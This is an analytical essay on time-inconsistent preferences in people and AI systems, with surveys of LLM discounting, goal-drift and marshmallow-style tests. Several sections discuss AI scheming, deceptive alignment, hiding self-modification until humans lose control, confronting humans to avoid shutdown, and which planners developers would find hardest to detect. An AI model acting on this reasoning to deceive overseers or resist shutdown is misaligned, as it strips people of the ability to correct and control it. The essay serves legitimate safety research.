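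A personal rule has no outside enforcer, so the person who wants an exception also decides whether to allow it. Ainslie discusses Richard Thaler's story about winning $300 in a football lottery. Someone suggested that he invest the money, which would have raised his income by $20 a year for life, but this seemed to miss the point of winning. In Ainslie's interpretation, Thaler could spend the windfall freely because it set no precedent for his ordinary income.

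Such an exception does little harm if it is rare and easy to recognise. But if the person can find something special about every occasion, they will again take the 6 today and plan to wait next time. A rule with a clear boundary, such as never smoking, leaves less room for such exceptions than a rule against smoking too much.

A strict rule can also do harm, because the person may keep it when breaking it would be better. Like the binding date in Laibson's model, it does not adjust to circumstances. *Repenting Hyperopia*, a study of excessive self-control, argues that people's regret at having resisted a temptation grows over time. This casts doubt on the assumption that people will always endorse the later, more virtuous choice in the long run.

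A rule that rests on precedent can collapse after a lapse, because the lapse gives the person reason to expect more. If they no longer believe that waiting today will lead to waiting later, they have only today's choice to weigh, and taking the 6 is worth 1.00 more to them than waiting. They could forgive the lapse and start again, but if they know in advance that this will be easy, they have little to lose by lapsing and the rule does little to restrain them.

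Separate rules for separate parts of life may limit the damage from a lapse, because breaking one rule need not predict breaking another. People seem to separate their choices in this way. In another of Khan and Dhar's experiments, 57 percent of participants chose the cookie when they expected no further choice. The share was 83 percent when they expected another choice of snacks. When they expected a choice between films, it was 63 percent, which was not reliably different from 57 percent.

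## What dynamic inconsistency would mean for a trained agent's long-range plan

An AI system would face the same problem as a person with a savings plan if it had to pass up nearer gains to reach a distant goal. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes one such plan, called scheming, in which a system performs well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith put the chance of this at about 25 percent for a goal-directed system that is somewhat above human level, understands its own situation, and was trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks.

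During training, a system could pursue its own goal openly and achieve a little of it before training changes the system. If it schemes, it behaves well instead, giving up that small gain for a chance of a much larger one once it is free of human control.

### How late the payoff can come

Carlsmith treats the time horizon of the system's goal as one of several conditions for scheming. Suppose training runs in ten-minute episodes and the system comes to care about getting gold coins over the next six months. If it can't escape for at least a year, it has no reason to scheme, because the payoff would come after the period it cares about. The horizon only has to reach the first good opportunity, though, and rapid progress in AI could bring that closer.

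The size of the possible gain also matters. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a system that wants as many paperclips as possible gives up making a dozen now for a very small chance of making 10^70 later. A system that only wants there to be at least one paperclip has little reason to wait. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also makes a long-horizon goal part of its definition of deceptive alignment, a close relative of scheming. The paper says that, of the factors that could lead to deceptive alignment, the most uncertain is whether training would produce undesirable goals of this kind.

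If the system is dynamically inconsistent, its plan must also still look best whenever a nearer gain becomes available. Suppose the plan pays off on day 1,000, and on day 500 the system has one chance to abandon it for a smaller gain. The system's discount function is d(t) = 1/(1 + t), with t in days.

- On day 0, the weights are 1/501 for the gain and 1/1,001 for the payoff. The system plans to wait if the payoff is more than about twice the gain.
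- On day 500, the gain has full weight and the payoff has a weight of 1/501. The system now waits only if the payoff is more than 501 times the gain.

The agent therefore abandons the plan if the payoff is between 2 and 501 times the gain. A quasi-hyperbolic chooser with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 abandons it only if the payoff is between 1 and 2 times the gain, and an exponential chooser never does.

By this arithmetic, dynamic inconsistency would do little to stop a plan with an enormous prize. If taking power is worth a million times the gain on day 500 and has a 1 percent chance of success, its expected value is 10,000 times that gain, and all three choosers that start the plan finish it. The inconsistency matters more for ordinary long tasks, where finishing is worth perhaps ten or a hundred times what the system could get by stopping early.

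If the same gain is available every day and taking it once ends the plan, the gain is hardest to resist on the first day. The hyperbolic system resists on day 0 only if the plan's payoff is more than 1,001 times the gain, but by day 999 a payoff of more than twice the gain is enough. Reversals are therefore a danger mainly when the temptation first appears, or grows, after the system has started the plan.

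### What training rewards and what the system values

These calculations use the system's own discount function. The training algorithm also has a discount function, usually an exponential one, but it only determines which behaviour training reinforces. The trained system may discount the future less or more steeply than the algorithm does, or not at all.

Carlsmith imagines training a system to collect gold coins, with rewards that depend only on the next ten minutes. The system might learn the goal of getting coins within those ten minutes or over all time, and both goals can earn the same reward in training. He compares this to evolution, which has been running for only a few billion years but has produced some people who try to influence what happens a trillion years from now.

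It can be hard to identify even the time period whose results training rewards. Carlsmith describes a 2020 experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which a simple agent chose each day between taking 1 unit of reward and giving 10 units to the next day's agent. Each day counted as a separate episode, so an algorithm that optimizes only for the current episode should learn to take the 1 unit. Policy-gradient training, which directly reinforces actions that score well, did learn this. But in two of the five results that Carlsmith reproduces for Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, the agents learned to give almost 90 percent of the time. His tentative explanation is that agents that usually gave had usually received a gift the day before, so giving became associated with high rewards.

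The system may measure time in units such as clicks rather than days. During training, it might learn to finish a task within 100 clicks, which could take a minute or a month once the system is in use. Carlsmith thinks this makes a system's goals more likely to extend beyond the episode.

The system may also not fit any discount function well. Carlsmith contrasts a clean design, in which a goal directs a separate capacity for planning, with a messier one made up of habits and impulses. His human example is someone who doesn't want a cookie until they walk past the jar, and then takes one without deciding to. A messy system might drop a long plan because an opportunity triggered a habit. An observer could mistake that for a preference reversal, although the system had never compared the two rewards. Carlsmith suspects that scheming requires a somewhat cleaner design than being helpful does,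 because a schemer's good behaviour has to depend on a calculation about power.

### Three kinds of artificial agent

If an agent does discount non-exponentially, whether it follows its long-range plan depends on how it chooses its actions. Each of the three planners in the gym example has a rough counterpart in machine learning, though this match is inferred from their definitions rather than from experiments.

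**Training on whole episodes.** Suppose training scores each complete episode from its start and reinforces high-scoring behavior. In the running example, the 6 is available on day 5 and the 10 on day 6. Taking the 6 scores 1.00 and waiting scores 1.43, so the agent learns to wait. It never compares the 6 with the 10 discounted to 5, because nothing restarts the discount curve on day 5. It behaves like a resolute planner without needing willpower, provided it can tell how much time has passed. This applies only to plans that fit within an episode.

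An agent that recalculates the best plan before each action, restarting its discount curve from the present each time, behaves like the naive planner.

*A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (Lesmana and Pun, 2021) presents a training method that works backwards from the last choice to produce a sophisticated agent, one that predicts its own later choices. Lesmana and Pun often prefer this to a plan fixed at the start, which may fit badly if the world differs from what the agent expected, especially over a long period.

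We can model a long-range plan with the numbers from the gym example. The agent gets −1 for preparing, −16 for holding back one step later, and a payoff of 30 one step after that.

| How the agent chooses | Planner it resembles | What happens to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| It follows a policy that training scored on whole episodes | Resolute | It prepares, holds back and collects the 30 |
| It replans at each step | Naive | It prepares, then gives up instead of holding back |
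| It predicts its own later choices | Sophisticated | It never starts, unless it can bind its later self |

Developers trying to catch a harmful plan would probably find the naive agent easiest to detect, because it prepares for the plan and then abandons it for a nearer reward. The sophisticated agent leaves no abandoned preparations to find. It has no plan to hide unless it can bind itself to one, in which case it behaves like the resolute agent.

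A naive agent may become sophisticated through repetition. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, consider an agent that repeats the same problem, sees what it did in the previous round, and chooses as if its later selves will do the same again. They prove that if the agent has to stop by period T, it becomes sophisticated after at most T − 1 rounds, because each round corrects at least one more step, working back from the end.

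The cinema coupon shows how this happens. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, and anything later counts for half.

1. At first the naive agent uses the coupon on the film worth 8.
2. In the next round, it expects to take the 8 in week three. In week two that counts as only 4, so it takes the film worth 5.
3. In the round after that, it expects to take the 5 in week two. In week one that counts as only 2.5, so it takes the film worth 3.

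The coupon has to be used by the fourth week, which is period 3 when counting from 0, so the two rounds of learning match Hu and Zhou's limit. The agent learns from experience to predict accurately, but ends up with a worse film. In a long-range plan, the same process would teach the agent to give up sooner or never begin. But Hu and Zhou's result is about an idealised procedure, and a trained system might learn something else from its failures, such as how to commit itself in advance.

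### Would the agent rewrite its own discounting?

A person can't edit their discount function, but an AI system might be able to edit its own code. A sophisticated hyperbolic agent has a reason to use this ability to change its later selves, because it expects them to undo its plans. It has no reason to want them to be exponential, although one common argument holds that it would make itself exponential because exponential discounting is stable.

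What a trained agent would want from its later selves depends on how it judges the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent foresees the effects of a change and evaluates them by its current goals. Otherwise it might switch to a goal that is easier to achieve. An agent that judges by its current goals will also judge by its current discount weights, so it will want its later selves to keep using those weights, each attached to its original date.

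In a short online post, *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, abramdemski (2012) proposed that a hyperbolic agent that could modify itself perfectly would fix its hyperbolic discount curve to one point in time. Its discounting would then flatten out over the rest of its life.

Suppose an agent with the discount function d(t) = 1/(1 + t) fixes its weights for all future days on day 0. The weights for days 10 and 11 are then 1/11 and 1/12, and they stay the same when day 10 arrives. If the agent can take a reward of 6 on day 10 or a reward of 10 on day 11, it compares 6/11 (0.55) with 10/12 (0.83) and waits. If the curve restarted each day instead, the later reward would be discounted by half on day 10, so the agent would compare 6 with 5 and take the 6. The table shows how large an immediate reward has to be to match a reward of 10 a day later.

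| Day of the choice | Curve restarts each day | Curve frozen on day 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 6.67 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.17 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 9.90 |

The frozen agent becomes more patient over time. No exponential curve would match its preferences, because γ would have to be 1/2 for the first day and 11/12 for the eleventh. If the agent made itself exponential with γ = 1/2, it would take the reward of 6 on day 10, which is what it was trying to prevent.

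The frozen curve is consistent because its weights stay attached to dates, as Lattimore and Hutter's theorem requires. The agent would still look hyperbolic to anyone who questioned it in a single sitting. On day 10, its weight for a reward t days away, relative to an immediate one, is 11/(11 + t), which is a hyperbola with k = 1/11. Its answers would include static reversals even though it would keep its plans.

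The result depends on when the agent makes the change. An agent that freezes its curve on day 0 will wait on day 5, when the 6 becomes available. An agent that delays the change until day 5 will take the 6, because by then it already prefers it. A naive agent wouldn't see any need to change, for the same reason that it wouldn't pay for a commitment device.

The post also says an agent could become consistent by accepting its future preferences instead of overriding them. It would then adopt a constant discount rate, possibly a very steep one. The post suggests, as a guess, that people do this when they decide to live in the present. An agent might end up discounting exponentially like this if it couldn't control its later selves, but the frozen curve is better by its present weights.

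### Must a capable agent be consistent?

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level, need not be time consistent. Theorists often assume that an AGI would be rational in the economist's sense, with preferences that rank every pair of options without forming a cycle. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that a system can be rational in this sense and still disagree with its later self. Their argument is close to Strotz's defence of inconsistent people.

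In their example, an agent with d(t) = 1/(1 + t) plans on Monday to wait for a reward of 30 on Wednesday, but takes 16 on Tuesday instead. Their remedy uses the same frozen curve, replacing the discount weight with 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of periods since the agent changed itself. If it makes the change on Monday, m is 1 on Tuesday. The rewards are then worth 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, just as they were on Monday, so the agent waits.

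They give six reasons why an agent might not make the change, at least at first:

- Its designers may have prevented it from altering its own goals.
- It may dislike changing itself, or the change may conflict with something else it values.
- It may be able to bind its later self in another way.
- It may want to hide its ability to modify itself until humans can no longer control it.
- Even a brief delay may cost too much if it is racing to gather resources.
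- It may have no reliable measure of elapsed time, because clocks run differently at high speed or near a black hole.

The third reason covers some strange commitment devices. An agent could leave its later self with less intelligence, fewer resources or worse information, but with a clear record of the original plan. The later self might then follow the plan because it knew its predecessor was better placed to decide. Miller and Yampolskiy note that this is dangerous if the later self makes poor decisions, and that it won't work if the agent can't specify in advance what to do in most situations.

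The fourth reason has a difficulty, because hiding until humans lose control is itself a long-range plan, and the agent would have to carry it out while its preferences were still inconsistent. It could do so only if the plan survived the temptations along the way, or if it had some other way to bind itself. As for the sixth, a program could lose track of time without being near a black hole if people paused and restarted it.

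Miller and Yampolskiy also argue that if an AGI's goals emerge unpredictably from its code, those goals will almost certainly be inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. This is the weakest part of their argument, because training doesn't pick a discount function at random. A system that gives equal weight to every date is also consistent, though it is exponential only in the trivial sense that its discount rate is zero. Carlsmith mentions that training might favour equal weighting because it is simpler, though he considers this only weak evidence.

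Inconsistency could still arise in more ordinary ways. A system might copy it from human preferences, as Miller and Yampolskiy suggest. Designers might also introduce it, because any change to a consistent objective can make it inconsistent, as Lesmana and Pun note. In finance, for example, the change might be subtracting a penalty for variable returns. Lesmana and Pun also cite a 2019 study by Fedus and colleagues in which training an agent on hyperbolic discounting as a side task improved its performance in several domains.

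Markets would hide some of this inconsistency. Miller and Yampolskiy show that an agent able to borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially, whatever its other preferences. In their example, the agent could borrow against Wednesday's 30 at any ordinary interest rate and have far more than 16 to spend on Tuesday. Reversals are therefore more likely over things the agent can't move between dates, much as people show more present bias about work than about money.

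Miller and Yampolskiy urge programmers to choose consistent preferences if they can, because an inconsistent system isn't even aligned with its own future self. Consistency would make the system's behaviour easier to predict, which helps if its goal is good. But if the goal is harmful, consistency also makes the system more likely to carry out its plan.

### Steep discounting as a safety measure

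If scheming requires patience, designers might try to make AI systems impatient. *Can time preferences make AI safe?*, an online post, proposes this for an oracle, a system that only answers questions. The value of everything the oracle cares about would drop to zero on a set date and stay there, so it would gain nothing from a deception that benefited it only after that date. It might even reveal the deception to its operators if doing so got it something it valued sooner. The oracle would need a clock that it couldn't alter, and the post suggests one based on radioactive decay.

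The oracle would be time consistent because its end date is fixed, so it would have no reason to change that date. A system that always cares only about the next hour would have a reason to change its horizon. If it froze the weight it gives to each date, it would stop caring about anything after the first hour, whereas the same change would make a hyperbolic agent more patient.

A system's initial steepness of discounting isn't enough to predict how it values distant rewards, because the shape of the curve matters much more over long delays. Suppose two systems each discount a reward by half over the first hour, one exponentially (γ = 1/2 per hour) and the other hyperbolically (k = 1 per hour). For a payoff a week away to outweigh an immediate gain, it must be more than about 4 × 10^50 times as large for the exponential system, but only more than 169 times as large for the hyperbolic one.

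*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds that an agent that discounts exponentially and whose goals conflict with ours has an incentive to confront humans only if its discount factor γ is above a critical value. That value depends on how much the agent would lose by confronting humans and on the chance that they will shut it down. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 unit per step indefinitely, with a 10 percent chance of shutdown after each step. It can remove that risk immediately by confronting humans, but it loses 1 unit by doing so. Staying under control is worth 1/(1 − 0.9γ), and confrontation is worth 1/(1 − γ) − 1, which is larger only if γ is above about 0.76.

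A hyperbolic agent has no such threshold in this case. However large k is, the weights 1/(1 + kt) add up to infinity over an endless future, so the agent would accept any finite loss to remove the risk. With an end date, the total is finite, but the weights decline so slowly that hyperbolic discounting is still a poor safeguard.

Even the right kind of impatience has drawbacks. A system that ignores everything after an hour will also ignore any harm it causes after that. If it can gain power and get what it wants at the same time, impatience won't stop it from doing both. A shorter horizon can also make a system more reckless. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies agents that must stop when a limited budget runs out. The best policy can be risk-seeking over a short horizon but neutral or cautious over a long one, since an agent with few steps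 left has less to lose by running out. If people care about a longer period than the agent does, it may take risks that they would reject.

Limiting the horizon in training is a more practical version of the idea. *MONA* (2025) proposes training a system to optimise over only a few steps, while an overseer considers longer-term consequences when deciding whether to approve its actions. Choosing the length of the horizon means trading safety against performance. The method doesn't guarantee safety. The system could still exploit a loophole that takes more steps if the first few happened to score well, although the paper describes this as highly unlikely without deliberate planning.

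Training on short tasks doesn't ensure that the system will value only short-term results. Carlsmith suggests testing for longer-term goals by offering the system fewer coins within the episode in exchange for more later, and training it not to accept. But he expects this to work best before the system understands that it is in training. After that, a system that wants coins over all time might turn down the offer to avoid being changed, and so look like one that cares only about the present.

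## What tests of language models show about patience and plan-keeping

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict text from large amounts of human writing. Developers increasingly run them as agents that take many actions in a row. Researchers have asked these models the kinds of money questions that Thaler asked people. They have also had agents wait for rewards or pursue goals over dozens of steps, which comes closer to testing whether agents keep to a long-range plan. But an agent can abandon a plan for reasons unrelated to discounting, such as a persuasive message or a misread instruction.

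### Choices between sums of money

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum of between $500 and $30,000 paid one month to five years later. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum at which the model was equally likely to choose either payment. A hyperbola closely fitted the resulting discount weights for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, while an exponential fitted them poorly. As models got larger, the hyperbola fitted better and the exponential fitted worse.

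The researchers excluded models that didn't give consistent curves from this trend. The earlier payment was also always immediate, so the experiment had no pairs of payments that both lie in the future and couldn't reveal even a static reversal. Mazeika and colleagues infer from the hyperbolic shape that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but that weight also depends on k. A hyperbola with k = 1 per month gives a payment five years away a weight of less than 2 percent, while an exponential that loses 1 percent a month gives it 55 percent.

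GPT-4o looked much less orderly in another experiment. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models lists of eight choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked each model to name the row at which it would switch to the later payment. GPT-4o gave scattered answers to the same list, and it tended to discount more steeply when told to be future-oriented. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both work through a problem before answering, shifted strongly in the intended direction. The two results for GPT-4o can both be right, because Mazeika and colleagues combined many answers for each delay, and the average of many unsteady answers can follow a smooth curve.

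In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a 27-question test used in research on people. The models' answers implied a discount rate, k, below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, $100 in 30 days is worth more than $87 now to the models and about $72 to people. But this patience was unstable, as reasoning step by step pushed a model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) towards immediate payments and one with 8 billion towards later ones.

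Some of the choices in that study were plain errors. The researchers offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of between one and five years, so only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, picked the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Larger commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time.

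Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, looked at how much extra money a model wants for a longer wait. For a hyperbolic chooser, the answer is simple when the earlier payment is immediate. The chooser is indifferent when

smaller sum = larger sum/(1 + k × delay),

so the premium on the smaller sum equals k times the delay. With k = 0.01 per day, it is 30 percent for 30 days and 60 percent for 60 days. Most of the models showed no orderly trade-off of this kind. A version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before answering even wanted a smaller premium for a longer wait, which no ordinary discount function allows. The larger Qwen3-8B wanted more for longer waits, as expected, though it discounted short delays only weakly. The equation that the researchers fitted includes the gap between the payments but not how soon the first one arrives, so it can't detect present bias.

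More capable models seem to give more consistent answers. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests for language models, offers a choice between $100 now and a larger sum later, at four different delays, and scores how far a model's choices reflect a steady tendency rather than noise. At a delay of one year, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet was more consistent than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Developers may also be able to alter a model's patience by changing its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a pattern in the activations of Qwen3-4B that distinguished long-term from short-term answers. Adding this pattern at one layer multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. In open-ended answers, the model's advice shifted from handling immediate problems to strategy. Adding the pattern more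 strongly made the writing worse. The researchers measured the odds of particular answers, so the result doesn't show that they changed the model's k.

### What the fitted curves can show

A model that answers hypothetical questions receives no money and doesn't wait for a reward. Its answers can show whether its stated choices follow a pattern and how steeply they discount delayed rewards, but not where the pattern comes from.

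One likely source is human text, since a model's training data includes people's own choices about time and decades of research on hyperbolic discounting. In the study by Mazyaki and colleagues, one model's explanation of its answer cited that research as the basis. Such explanations can be wrong, but imitation would also account for the trend with size, since larger models generally learn more of what their training text contains.

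Another possibility is that the language models have trouble valuing delayed payments, as people did in the experiments by Enke and colleagues. Mazeika and colleagues told the models to reply with a single letter, which left no room for calculation. Researchers could test this explanation by giving language models the shrunk payments from Enke's experiments, which involve no delay. Gabaix and Laibson's noisy-forecast model would be harder to rule out, because in it uncertainty about the reward itself produces a hyperbola.

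The way researchers estimate discount curves also exposes them to small effects of wording. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested 12 models on choices between investments with different risks. The models ranked the investments fairly consistently, but the strength of their preferences changed when the researchers moved an option to another position or added a clearly worse one. A language model turns the difference in its scores for two options into a probability of choosing the first:

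probability = 1/(1 + e^(−difference)).

Suppose moving an option down the list lowers its score by 0.5. If it was ahead by 3, the chance of choosing it falls only from 95 to 92 percent. If it was ahead by 0.2, the chance falls from 55 to 43 percent, and the model is now slightly more likely to choose the other option than this one. Every point on a discount curve is one where the two options are about equally good, so the curve depends on the choices that are easiest to change.

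Stated preferences may also be a poor guide to what an agent does. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared models' answers to 15 standard preference tests with their choices in three games about shared resources. The tests, which concerned fairness and the environment rather than time, did not consistently predict behaviour in the games. There is no obvious reason to expect questions about delayed payments to predict behaviour better.

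### Waiting for a second marshmallow

In the Stanford marshmallow experiments, children could have one treat immediately or wait for a better reward. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, turned this into a 20-step task, with each step standing for a minute. At every step the agent replies that it waits or eats the marshmallow. Eating earns 1 point and ends the run, while waiting to the end earns 2.

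The researchers ran the task 84,540 times on eight models, most of them small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. They report that 17.6 percent of agents ate early, although their count of 14,025 comes to 16.6 percent of the runs. About 6.2 percent of agents ate at the first step, and each later step added an average of only about 0.6 percentage points.

Discounting could explain why some models eat the marshmallow at the first step. With 20 steps to go, a hyperbolic chooser compares 1 with 2/(1 + 20k) and eats at once if k is above 0.05. If k is lower, it waits, and waiting becomes more attractive at each later step because the second marshmallow is closer. The same is true under exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting. So if an agent with a fixed discount function waits at the first step, it should wait until the end. If its choices are slightly random, it may eat later,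 but this should become rarer as the end approaches. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, the risk of eating rose again late in the task, which is the opposite of what discounting predicts.

Each agent wrote down its reasoning before it ate. The researchers used another model to sort these reasons into seven categories and checked a sample by hand. Overall, 37 percent of the reasons were about impulse or craving, 34 percent about costs and benefits, 13 percent about rules or self-control, and 11 percent about tiredness or boredom. Craving accounted for 43 percent of the reasons in the first six steps but 16 percent in the last six, when costs and benefits accounted for 42 percent and tiredness for 20 percent.

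These late reasons make little sense, because near the end an agent can double its reward by waiting only a few more minutes, which makes waiting more worthwhile than at any earlier point. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models probably reproduce the way people write about self-control. Late explanations were also more likely to contain statements in favour of both waiting and eating, though only 2.8 percent of them did.

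The role assigned to the agent mattered much more than the passage of time. Some prompts told the agent it was a child, an adult or an elderly person, and some told it that it craved marshmallows. At any given step, the odds of eating were 8.7 times as high for a "child" as for an "adult", and 5.6 times as high for an "elderly" agent. A companion study, *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026), ran the task 19,200 times on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. About 24 percent of agents ate early. When the prompts mentioned neither age nor cravings, almost every agent waited to the end.

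The rewards and the delay were the same with and without the roles, so most early eating by this model seems to be role-play. A role could make the model discount more steeply, but the prompt would still be the cause of the early eating, not the approach of a reward. Making agents question themselves before answering raised the odds of eating by 42 percent in the companion study and by 10 percent across the eight models.

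### Keeping an assigned goal

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure, over many steps, from the goal it was given. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it in a simulated investment firm. The agent's instructions were either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, it received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no order to change goals.

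The drift score compares each run with one that had no such pressure. If the agent put 80 percent of its available money into the right stocks without pressure and 60 percent with it, the score is 0.2. All four models drifted, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. A more emphatic instruction to ignore the other goal reduced drift in every case.

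In another version of the task, which was more like a long-range plan, the agent first had to pursue profits temporarily, then switch to cutting emissions once the firm was large enough. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted from the final goal, either failing to switch or leaving money in the old stocks. Arike and colleagues found evidence that models copy patterns in their own record more as it gets longer. This behavior is closer to inertia than to temptation, since no reward was getting nearer.

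*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation with clearer instructions and found almost no drift over 30 steps in newer models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. The older GPT-4o-mini still drifted. The researchers then gave the newer models the full record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had abandoned the profit goal, and had them take over for ten more steps.

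Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before acting usually recognised the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a harder test, where GPT-4o-mini's record included a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did so. The goal and the pressure were the same as before, so the difference must come from what the earlier agent had left in the record.

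Some of the apparent drift also came from agents reading their instructions narrowly. Many agents invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. When the instructions didn't say explicitly that existing holdings had to serve the goal too, even GPT-5-mini failed to return fully to the goal.

The record can also keep an agent on its earlier plan. In another test, Menon and colleagues edited the agent's original instructions after 15 steps, replacing the profit goal with the emissions goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to follow the new goal. These runs alone don't show that the models were resolute, because the same tendency could make an agent persist with a harmful plan or drop a good one, depending on what is in the record.

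These results come from ten runs per condition, and individual runs often differed. In a second simulation, where agents decided the order of patients in an emergency room, the effect of another agent's record depended heavily on the setting. The newest model in the study is about a year old, so the results may not apply to current systems.

In *The Seeds of Scheming*, Yang (2025) uses a simpler test for what philosophers call weakness of will, or acting against one's own better judgement. Yang first checks that a model can answer a factual question, such as the capital of France, then repeats the question after a passage of unrelated text or with a "temptation" to answer wrongly. Three small models still answered correctly 98 to 100 percent of the time after the unrelated text, and 83 to 97 percent of the time with the temptation.

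Each temptation was a claim that many people believe a different answer, a wrong option in a multiple-choice list, or a leading question. None offered the model a reward, so the test measures suggestibility, which can make an agent abandon a plan but has nothing to do with discounting.

### Promises and self-binding

Researchers do not yet seem to have tested whether a language model would pay for a commitment device, but two experiments are relevant.

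*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six simple games. Each agent's intended move was announced publicly, but the agent could then privately choose another. Agents departed from the announced move in about 57 percent of scenarios, and most of the models usually did so without mentioning that they were breaking a promise. Some of these departures made every player better off. The researchers also tested every combination of announcements, so an agent's announced move wasn't necessarily one it would have chosen. Each game had only one round, so no reward got closer between the promise and the move. The promises also carried no penalty for breaking them, which made them very weak commitment devices.

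Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare possible futures, including some in which the model's preference between two outcomes had flipped. Larger models were more averse to futures in which a strong preference had flipped. A sophisticated agent needs a similar attitude to want to restrain its later self. But the question described a change in the model's values, not a reversal caused by a nearby reward, and the models could not act to prevent the change.

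### Testing for a dynamic reversal

In the marshmallow task, the smaller reward is available from the start and only the larger one gets closer. A test for a dynamic reversal needs both rewards to start far away. Suppose an agent chooses at step 0 between a reward of 6 at step 50 and a reward of 10 at step 55. If its discount function is d(t) = 1/(1 + t), the agent should plan to wait for the 10 but begin to prefer the 6 at step 44, six steps before the 6 becomes available. The researcher would offer the choice again at step 50, with the same rewards and no new arguments.

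The rewards would have to be things the agent's choices show it values, such as time on a task it reliably picks over others. If the instructions tell it to collect as many points as possible, taking the 6 is an error and isn't evidence about its time preference.

Some agents will change their minds even when neither reward is immediate. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that agents' preferred action changed six times on average while they reasoned about a single decision. Even when an agent was more than 90 percent confident, its preference had a 9 percent chance of changing again. A control group should therefore repeat the choice after 50 steps with both rewards still far away. If 30 of 100 agents switch to the reward of 6 when it is immediate, but 25 of 100 also switch when it is distant, immediacy explains at most a small part of the change.

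The researcher would also need to vary what the agent remembers. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) shows that a model's earlier answer influences its next one even when it isn't asked to be consistent. An agent that sees its original choice may therefore repeat it just because it saw it. Testing a fresh copy of the model with no record of the first choice avoids this problem.

Static reversals are also more informative in fresh copies of a model than in people. People often violate Halevy's condition of time invariance, but an unchanged model given exactly the same text will choose with the same probabilities on Monday and on Saturday. If it prefers the 10 when both rewards are distant and the 6 when the 6 is immediate, a copy that takes over on Saturday will tend to undo the plan made on Monday. An agent that keeps its whole record may behave differently.

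The table shows how the main causes would affect agents that had planned to wait for the 10.

| What the researcher changes | Change in valuation | Pressure from context | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 6 becomes immediate | More switches to the 6 | No effect | No effect |
| The record shows another agent taking the 6, with both rewards distant | No effect | More switches to the 6 | No effect |
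| Nothing, and the choice is repeated | No switches | No switches | Some switches, also among agents that had chosen the 6 |

When an experiment's design can't separate the causes, a statistical model might help. Abels and colleagues fitted one with separate terms for discounting, planning only one step ahead, repeating the previous action and choosing at random. A model fitted to one game could still partly predict choices in the others. Its discounting term is exponential, so researchers would have to add a β parameter to look for present bias.

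The same set-up could test for self-binding. At step 0, the researcher would ask the agent to predict its later choice and offer to remove the 6 for a small price. Only a sophisticated agent that expects to give in should pay. For some agents, the researcher should instead offer to remove the 10, because a model trained to be agreeable might accept any offer, like the gym members who took contracts in both directions.
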